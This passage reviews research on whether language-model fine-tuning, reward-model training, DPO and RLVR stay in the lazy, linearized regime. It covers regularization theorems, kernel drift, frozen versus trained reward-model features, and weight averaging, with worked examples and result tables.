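### Using a penalty to keep training linear

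A developer can also try to force fine-tuning into the lazy regime. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add the penalty from the bandit proofs, ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, to a squared loss. They apply it only at steps where pulling the weights back toward θ₀ does not raise the loss on the data.

Their Theorem 2 limits how far the weights can move by training time t:

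‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2gE · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ,

where E is the size of the initial errors and g now bounds the gradient near the starting point. Without a penalty, the limit is 2gEt, which grows for as long as training continues. With one, it never exceeds 2gE/λ. (The weight radius in the bandit proofs shrinks more slowly, as 1/√λ.)

Theorem 3 turns this into a bound on the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of a linear model trained for the same time:

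gap ≤ 2g²E · (4HE/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ).

The bound grows like t² at first and then like t, so it rises without limit even with a penalty. Neither model's training error ever exceeds E, so their outputs can never differ by more than 2E. The bound passes 2E, and so becomes useless, by the time t reaches 1/g² + 1/λ. With λ = g², that takes about three gradient steps of the largest stable size.

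Theorem 4 gives a penalty λ large enough to keep the weights within a distance r of their initial values, where the values of g and H are valid. If λ is at least 2gE/r, the weights never leave this region and Theorem 3 applies for the whole run, although its bound still grows with t.

In the proof, the linear model trains without the penalty. Even if the network were exactly linear, the penalty alone would make the two models differ, and the bound would still be positive. The bound therefore limits a difference that comes partly from the penalty.

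Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the approach on RoBERTa-base with rank-8 adapters, using cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimizer, a version of Adam with weight decay. The table gives some of their results on SST-2 and on CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

| λ | CoLA: distance | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
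| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A moderate penalty caused little or no loss of accuracy, and accuracy on SST-2 was highest, at 93.0%, with λ = 0.5. On CoLA, raising λ from 0 to 50 cut the distance the weights moved by 71%, but it cut the gap between the fine-tuned and linearized models by only 28%. For a smooth model with a fixed curvature, the linearization error shrinks with the square of the distance, so the gap should have fallen by more than 90%. On SST-2, the gap was smaller with no penalty than with λ = 0.1, even though the weights moved much further without the penalty. The measured gap may therefore reflect much besides curvature, such as the two models having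 been trained to different weights.

The two models' predictions on SST-2 also differed considerably, with a KL divergence of 0.54 without a penalty and 0.43 even with λ = 10. If these are averages per example, 0.54 is roughly the divergence between a 96% confident prediction and a 50% one.

Without values for g and H, the theorems do not give an expected gap to compare with these figures. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues estimate a smoothness constant, but it measures how fast the output changes with the input, and the theorems require the rate at which it changes with the weights.

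The paper's title is broader than its analysis, which "only applies to the explicitly regularized variant of fine-tuning". The analysis shows that a developer can keep fine-tuning near the linear regime by adding a penalty, but not that ordinary fine-tuning stays there without one. The authors believe that ordinary fine-tuning may sometimes act as if it had such a penalty, but they leave that case to future work.

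### Kernel drift and reinforcement learning

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel stays stable when training starts from pretrained rather than random weights, including for transformer decoders. The proof still requires the network to be sufficiently wide.

Whether a language model's kernel counts as stable during fine-tuning depends on the measure used. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes but its direction hardly does. The cosine similarity between the initial and later kernel matrices, which ignores their overall size, stayed above 0.99. The paper takes this as a sign that fine-tuning mostly amplifies features the model already has.

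Cosine similarity between the kernel matrices before and after training could miss the changes that matter for a reward model. Suppose the kernel of each of two responses with itself is 100, and the kernel between them is 99. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the kernel of that difference is 100 + 100 − 2·99 = 2. If training lowers the 99 to 97, the kernel of the difference triples to 6, but the cosine similarity is still above 0.9999. Two responses to the same prompt often share most of their gradient, so experimenters should measure drift on score differences.

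The most recent direct test concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared trained models' next-token probabilities with those of their linearizations and measured how far the models' features drifted. They found that the linearization was often a good approximation and that the features changed very little, and concluded that RLVR training is lazy.

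They regard this as a limitation. In a smaller experiment, they pretrained an image classifier on digits with very uneven class frequencies, then continued with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the frequencies had been, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. Its initial kernel also fitted their labels less well, as measured by

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ · ‖y‖²),

where K is the kernel matrix and y the vector of labels. A lazy network learns slowly when this number is low. According to Nguyen and colleagues, long training on hard problems can gradually take a model out of the lazy regime, although it may then forget how to solve easier ones.

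A developer could calculate the same alignment for a reward model before training. K would be the kernel of the score differences, with the preferred response first in each pair, and y would be a list of ones. A low alignment would suggest that the model has to learn new features to fit the preferences.

### Preference losses

Most of these experiments trained on labelled examples or verifiable rewards. The closest to a direct test with a preference loss is Shiromani's comparison of linearized and actual effects on next-token probabilities, which included a DPO update.

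Theory has gone further than measurement here. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that DPO is linear and work out what follows. Let Φ be the gradient of the score difference for one pair at the initial weights, and Δθ the weight change. The loss on that pair is then

log(1 + e^(−Φ·Δθ)),

which is ordinary logistic regression with Φ as the features. The same formula holds for a linearized reward model whose scores start equal. If some weight change ranks every training pair correctly, the direction of Δθ converges to the one that makes the smallest lead as large as possible. A limited number of difficult pairs, called support pairs, determine this direction.

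The direction converges only as training time goes to infinity, and the linear model's weights grow without bound along the way. A real network's linearization, which this result assumes, would normally fail long before then. Early in training, all pairs have about equal weight in the gradient, so the update is close to the sum of their feature vectors.

Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 models on 1,000 pairs and added up how strongly each pair had pulled on the weights. The difficult pairs gained influence slowly. The top 10% of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total at the start and 40% to 44% after 1,000 epochs. This fits the linear theory but does not test linearity, because the Bradley-Terry loss gives less weight to pairs that a model already ranks correctly, whether or not the model is linear.

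*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that DPO changes a model's representations more than other methods do. The team trained adapters on a four-billion-weight Qwen model, using DPO and five other losses on solutions to the same mathematics problems. They compared hidden states with CKA, a similarity score that is 1 for equivalent representations. Scores for supervised training and RIFT, which weights examples by reward, stayed above 0.99 at every layer. Similarity between DPO and two of the other methods started near 0.93 and fell to about 0.45 in the last third of the network.

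But these scores compare the trained models only with one another, so they don't show how far each moved from the original model. The DPO model may well have stayed close to the original while the others changed more. The DPO update was 13 times smaller than the supervised one, partly because its learning rate was ten times lower. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the original model scored 94.0%, the DPO model 94.2% and the supervised model 87.6%.

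The study's interpolation test is closer to a test of linearity. Nikolich and colleagues gradually replaced the RIFT update with the DPO update and measured the loss on the correct answers along the way. If the model's logits were linear in the weights, this loss would be convex along the path, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits. Convexity means that no point between two others can lie above the straight line connecting them. The researchers found no barrier between most other methods, but the loss rose from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64 on the way to DPO. If these points are evenly spaced, a linear model's loss at the middle one would be at most 6.23, so the model was not linear along this path.

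The last value, 8.64, is the DPO model's own loss, so the loss rises towards DPO instead of peaking between two good solutions. DPO's style also raises its loss, because the loss is computed on the final answer placed immediately after the question, and the DPO model usually writes a long solution first. The result is evidence of curvature somewhere between the two trained models, but the curvature could lie near the larger RIFT update, so the result doesn't show that DPO training left the lazy regime.

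### Longer training, higher learning rates and new scoring layers

Longer training makes κ larger because the scores change more. In the two-weight network that starts at (1, 1), the linearization misses 17% of the score when the preferred response leads by 1, 33% when it leads by 3, and 50% when it leads by 8. A reward model that is in the lazy regime after one pass through the data may therefore have left it after ten passes.

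Malladi and colleagues' results point the same way. Excluding TREC, an outlier, the kernel trailed prompted fine-tuning by an average of 2.3 points with 16 examples per label, 3.1 with 64 and 4.1 with 512. They raised the maximum number of training steps in proportion to the number of examples, so either could be responsible for the widening gap.

If every step is tiny and training stops at the same loss, the learning rate should hardly matter, because the weights follow nearly the same path at a different speed. In practice, developers take larger steps and often fix their number in advance. Jeffares and colleagues found that Adam needs a lower learning rate than plain gradient descent for even a single step to be nearly linear. In Shiromani's DPO runs, a tenfold increase in the learning rate moved the weights about ten times as far, which also makes the largest possible error, relative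 to the linearized change, ten times as large. Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel could solve AG News, a task of sorting news by topic, but that fine-tuning with Adam did not behave like the kernel. They suspect the learning rate was the reason. A very small one might have produced kernel behavior, but their search had picked a larger one because it gave the best accuracy.

Nikolich and colleagues' adapters show a similar effect. Two supervised runs with different random seeds produced updates with a cosine similarity of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. If the adapter's random starting matrix A barely moves, each run's update is confined to its own random directions, and the updates have little in common. At the highest learning rate, A probably turned towards directions that were useful in both runs, so the adapters were no longer lazy in their own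 parameters.

A new scoring layer has the most clear-cut effect. Let the score be v·h(x; θ), where h is the language model's last hidden state, θ its weights and v the scoring layer. If v starts at zero, the gradient with respect to θ is zero as well, and the linearization is

r_lin(x) = v·h(x; θ₀),

a linear scoring layer on a frozen language model. The rest of the score, v·(h(x; θ) − h(x; θ₀)), is linearization error, however little the weights have moved. Starting from a larger v makes training lazier, much like multiplying the output by a constant, because smaller changes in h are then enough to move the score. But when v starts at zero, a perfectly lazy reward model can be no better than the best linear layer on frozen features, and any accuracy beyond that has to come from leaving the initial linearization.

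## Frozen features, full training and weight averaging in reward models

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) has the closest thing in the literature to a direct test of fixed features in a reward model. With 400,000 preference pairs, a scoring layer trained on a frozen Gemma model with two billion weights ranked 63.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Training the language model as well raised accuracy to 72.1%, so the frozen features of the last hidden layer weren't enough to match it. But a lazy network also changes all of its layers slightly, so the gap doesn't show that the trained model learned features.

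### The same preferences with and without a trained language model

Yang and colleagues trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons, and also tested on two sets that differ from it. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chat answers. The trained versions used rank-32 adapters.

| Training pairs | Version | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
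|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | Trained, with text-generation loss | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Trained, with text-generation loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
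| 400,000 | Trained, with text-generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Fifty times as much data raised the frozen version's accuracy on Unified-Feedback by 1.6 points and the trained version's by 6.0. A shortage of data can't explain the frozen version's plateau, because a linear scoring layer on this model has only 2,048 weights. Estimating them from 400,000 comparisons typically adds about 0.003 to the average loss (the number of weights divided by twice the number of comparisons).

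The frozen version may have been at some disadvantage because Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for all of these models, which is low for a scoring layer that trains alone. With 8,000 pairs, the Adam optimizer could move each of the layer's weights by only about 0.005. With 400,000 pairs the limit was about 0.25, yet accuracy hardly changed, so undertraining is probably not the main cause. The main text describes the frozen version's scoring layer as nonlinear, but the appendix gives all baselines a linear one, so it is unclear which was used. If it was nonlinear, the case against the frozen features is stronger.

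A better scoring layer might still narrow the gap. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) trained reward models both fully and with a frozen one-billion-weight Llama model, and reported that a penalty that pushes many weights to zero can improve accuracy by at least 3%. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) built strong reward models from a linear head on frozen vision-language features, and found that the signals the head picked up depended on which layer it read. Yang and colleagues tested only the last layer.

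The trained version's lead was smaller on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 pairs, it led by 7.0 points on HHH-Alignment and 1.7 on MT-Bench. With 8,000 pairs, the frozen version led by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment, and the two were level on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the random scoring layer. The gradient of the score with respect to the last hidden state is the vector of scoring weights, so while those weights are still random, training pushes the hidden states along a random direction. This can damage features useful on other data.

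Their remedy is to keep the original output layer and train it to generate text from the same hidden states, with a weight of 0.01 in the total loss. This helped on every test. The versions in the table also have a larger, nonlinear scoring layer, but a version with a linear layer improved too. The remedy raised a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000 training pairs and from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000.

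Yang and colleagues report accuracy but not how far the hidden states moved, so their results don't show that good reward models need hidden states close to the pretrained ones. The extra loss also trains the model to write the preferred responses, which could move the hidden states further.

### Why a trained model can be lazy and still beat a frozen one

Suppose the last hidden state has 2,048 entries of typical size 1 and the scoring weights have typical size 0.1, so their norms are about 45 and 4.5. Shifting the hidden state by 0.66 in the direction of the scoring weights raises the score by 3, but this shift is only 1.5% of the hidden state's norm. If the shift is nearly linear in the weights of the lower layers, the reward model is lazy, even though it can rank pairs that no scoring layer on the frozen features could. With scoring weights of typical size 0.02, the same rise requires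 a shift of about 7%.

A frozen model of this kind has 2,048 fixed features. Linearizing the whole network gives one feature for each of its two billion weights, so the linearized model can fit far more functions.

Fitting a new scoring layer to a reward model's hidden states can show whether training changed them. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) froze several trained Llama reward models and fitted the same kind of linear layer to the hidden states of each. The models had been trained on a weaker model's labels, either naively or with ANCHOR, a method that preserves more of the pretrained representation. The linear layer was more accurate on ANCHOR's hidden states than on those from naive training, by 4.1 points on the data set used in training and by 4.9 and 0.9 points on two others. The training method therefore affected the information a linear layer could extract. But a linear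 layer with large weights can detect even a very small change in the hidden states, so these differences don't measure how much the features moved.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of frozen and fully trained reward models with a linearized one trained on the same pairs. Automatic differentiation can compute the linearized model's scores without storing two billion gradient entries for each response, so a training step would take only a few times as much compute as usual. If the linearized model did no better than the frozen one, the eight-point gain from full training would have to come from feature learning. If it matched the fully trained model, lazy training could explain the whole gain, but we would still have to measure the linearization error to tell whether the fully trained model had been lazy.

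As with adapters, the experimenter should fit the scoring layer on the frozen model before linearizing. If the scoring weights were random, the gradients for all the lower layers would pass through the same random direction.

The result is hard to guess because it depends on how simply human preferences are structured. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a single-index setting, where the reward depends on only one direction of the input, as in two of Zhou and colleagues' bandit simulations.

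A reward model can also work without a new scoring layer. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, asked a two-billion-weight Qwen model whether an image matched its prompt well and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Training this probability on preferences gave accuracy about two points lower than using a new scoring layer, but preserved much more of the model's ability to count objects and judge their positions. Part of the shortfall may come from the Bradley-Terry loss, which can't fall below 0.31 here because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. By the width-free criterion, a smaller change in the scores also makes lazy training more likely, but Su and colleagues did not test whether training was lazy.

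### Error bars that assume fixed features

Methods that choose which pairs to label often rely on the features that did badly in Yang and colleagues' comparison. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) assumes the true reward is linear in known features φ. It suggests getting φ by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, so the unknown weights are those of the last layer.

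For two responses with feature difference z, a linear method's error bar is proportional to

√(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V = λI + the sum of zzᵀ over past comparisons.

With 2,048 features, V has about 4 million entries, which is easy to store, but with one feature for each of two billion weights, it would have 4 × 10^18.

The linear reward is a modelling assumption here, and Yang and colleagues' results count against it for their model and data. If the true reward had been linear in the frozen features, a well-trained scoring layer with 400,000 comparisons should have been about as accurate as any reward model, but the version that also trained the language model was 8.3 points better. Error bars from the last layer don't cover this kind of error. When two responses have the same frozen features, the error bar on the difference between their rewards is always zero, even if people strongly prefer one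 and a trained language model could learn to tell them apart.

The small networks on top of embeddings in RewardUQ require a weaker assumption because the reward can be a nonlinear function of the embedding, although the embedding is still fixed.

*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* uses gradient features instead. Its algorithm picks the prompt with the most uncertain pair of responses, then chooses two responses as Verma and colleagues' method does. The network trains throughout, but the matrix V uses its gradients at the initial weights, and the input is a fixed embedding. The theory therefore assumes a suitable embedding and a network wide enough to stay lazy. The experiments tested neither assumption on a large reward model.

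There is also a problem with the proof that the gap between the best response and the learned choice shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. The proof relies on the smallest eigenvalue of V growing in proportion to T, which can't happen with the gradients of a ReLU network like the one in the paper. Raising a hidden unit's incoming weights by a small factor and lowering its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves every output unchanged. All the gradients are therefore perpendicular to that direction in weight space, and the smallest eigenvalue of V stays at its initial value. The algorithm could still work, because these directions don't affect any score, but the proof doesn't establish the 1/√T rate.

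### Direct preference heads

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, add a reward head to a language model that still generates text. They train the whole model together with the head because they consider the hidden states of a fine-tuned language model "likely sub-optimal for computing rewards".

Their experiments with frozen Qwen models support this for some tasks. They trained a nonlinear head on the final token's hidden state and compared it with the probabilities the same model assigned to the possible answers. For the 1.8-billion-weight chat model, the head scored 62.4 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, against 53.9 for the probabilities. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, the head scored 53.3, against 67.5 for the probabilities. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović conclude that the frozen hidden states lack rich enough features for reading comprehension.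 But the frozen model could still answer many of these questions, as its probabilities show. The probabilities draw on every token of an answer, whereas the head uses only the final token's hidden state, so the information may have been elsewhere in the network.

They did not train the Qwen models' other layers for comparison, but they trained their own model, with 551 million weights, then froze it and fitted new heads for each group of tasks. These heads scored only 0.1 to 0.3 points higher than the original head on their own tasks, so the hidden states already suited the original head after joint training.

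The joint training includes the ridge penalty from the bandit proofs, with strength β = 0.5 and the language model's weights before this stage as the reference, but the penalty was probably too weak to matter. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović apply it inside the optimizer, separately from the loss. If it works like weight decay in AdamW, each step moves the weights towards the reference by β times the learning rate times their distance from it. The learning rates over all 23,040 steps add up to about 0.038, so the penalty would have shortened the total distance by at most 2%. Over the same steps, Adam could have moved each weight by up to 0.038, which is more than the typical size of a language model's weights. The ablations vary the head, the loss and the base model, but not the penalty.

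### Averaging weights and averaging scores

Two reward models fine-tuned from the same language model can be combined by averaging their scores or by averaging their weights. If the score is linear in the weights, both give the same result. Otherwise a Taylor expansion gives the difference. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two sets of weights, δ = θ₂ − θ₁, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Then

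r(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) ≈ ½r(θ₁) + ½r(θ₂) − ⅛ δᵀHδ.

The last term vanishes if the score has no curvature between the two models. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of averaging on small PaLM reward models that score summaries. They first fitted the scoring layer on the frozen language model, then trained for 10,000 steps on preferences labelled by a larger model. The test set contained 92,000 pairs of summaries written by other models.

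The two methods had almost the same accuracy at every mixing ratio, between about 75.8% and 76.5%. This held for models that saw the data in a different order, used different learning rates or started from different checkpoints of the same language model. Averaging weights was slightly better. It was also useful in practice, since a policy trained with an averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. (*Rewarded soups* applies the same idea to policies trained on different rewards.)

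Equal accuracy is a lenient test because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. If both models rank a pair correctly by a wide margin, the averaged model will probably rank the pair correctly too, even if its scores are some way from the average of the two models' scores.

More fundamentally, averaging only tests for curvature along δ, the direction in which the two models differ. Any change that both models made during training cancels out. If one run of the two-weight network that starts at (1, 1) ends at (2, 2) and another ends at (2.1, 1.9), their scores are 3 and 2.99, with an average of 2.995. Averaging the weights gives (2.05, 1.95) and a score of 2.9975, which is almost the same. Yet the linearization at the starting weights misses a third of the score. The independent runs of Khan and colleagues' encoder also shared part of each update, and averaging would not test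 for curvature along that part.

Pretraining seems to be essential for weight averaging. Ramé and colleagues note that averaging fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights, and suggest that pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models in a convex region of the loss. Jeffares and colleagues study a related explanation, that averaging works once the gradients have stabilized during training. A network whose gradients stabilize halfway through training is nearly linear from then on, but its initial gradients may still predict the final scores poorly.

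Ramé and colleagues' results rule out an exactly linear score. They swapped a quarter of the training labels and again compared averaging weights with averaging scores. On the swapped pairs, weight averaging reproduced the wrong labels much less often. It was also slightly less accurate on the clean training pairs, but more accurate on the unfamiliar test set. If the score had been linear, both methods would have given identical scores, and so identical accuracy on every set. The curvature may still have been small, because when two responses score nearly the same, a slight departure from linearity can change which one scores higher.

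The paper explains this result through feature learning. Suppose each run learns a certain feature with probability p, and gives it a scoring weight only if it learns it. Averaging the scores of many runs keeps a share p of that feature's effect. Averaging the weights keeps a share p², because it multiplies the average feature by the average scoring weight. If one run in five memorizes a quirk of the data, averaging scores would keep 20% of the quirk's effect, and averaging weights would keep 4%. The square comes from the same product of two changing weights that makes the two-weight network nonlinear. In a lazy model, both kinds of averaging would keep a share p.

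### From the base model to the tuned one

Su and colleagues trained a scoring layer for one epoch, then the last nine language-model layers for three more. They then interpolated between the pretrained and fine-tuned language-model weights. Accuracy on image preferences was concave along this path, staying above the straight line between its values at the two ends, and the fine-tuned model was the most accurate.

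A concave accuracy curve does little to show whether the scores were linear. Suppose the preferred image scores 0.2 below the other image in the base model and 2 above it in the tuned one. If the difference changes linearly, the preferred image moves ahead 9% of the way from the base model to the tuned one. If it starts 2 below and ends 0.2 above, it moves ahead at 91%. A linear model's accuracy can therefore rise early or late, depending on the sizes of these differences. The Bradley-Terry loss would have been more informative, because it allows the same convexity test as Nikolich and colleagues' interpolation.

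On the visual understanding tests, accuracy fell below the straight line and was especially poor near the base model. This could be a sign of curvature, but the mixed models all used the tuned model's scoring layer, which may have been a bad match for hidden states close to the pretrained ones.

The same kind of path could give an estimate of the linearization error without any gradients. If the second derivative is constant along the path,

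linearization error ≈ 4 × (average of the scores at the two ends − score at the midpoint).

For the two-weight network that goes from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the scores at the ends are 0 and 3, and the score at the midpoint is 1.25. The formula gives 4 × (1.5 − 1.25) = 1, which is the part of the score that the linearization misses. For a reward model, the experimenter would interpolate all the weights, including the scoring layer, and apply the formula to the score difference of each held-out pair. A few more points along the path would show whether the curvature is roughly constant. A score difference that changes linearly can cross zero only once, so if a pair changes order twice on the way from the base model to the tuned one, its score difference is not linear in the weights.
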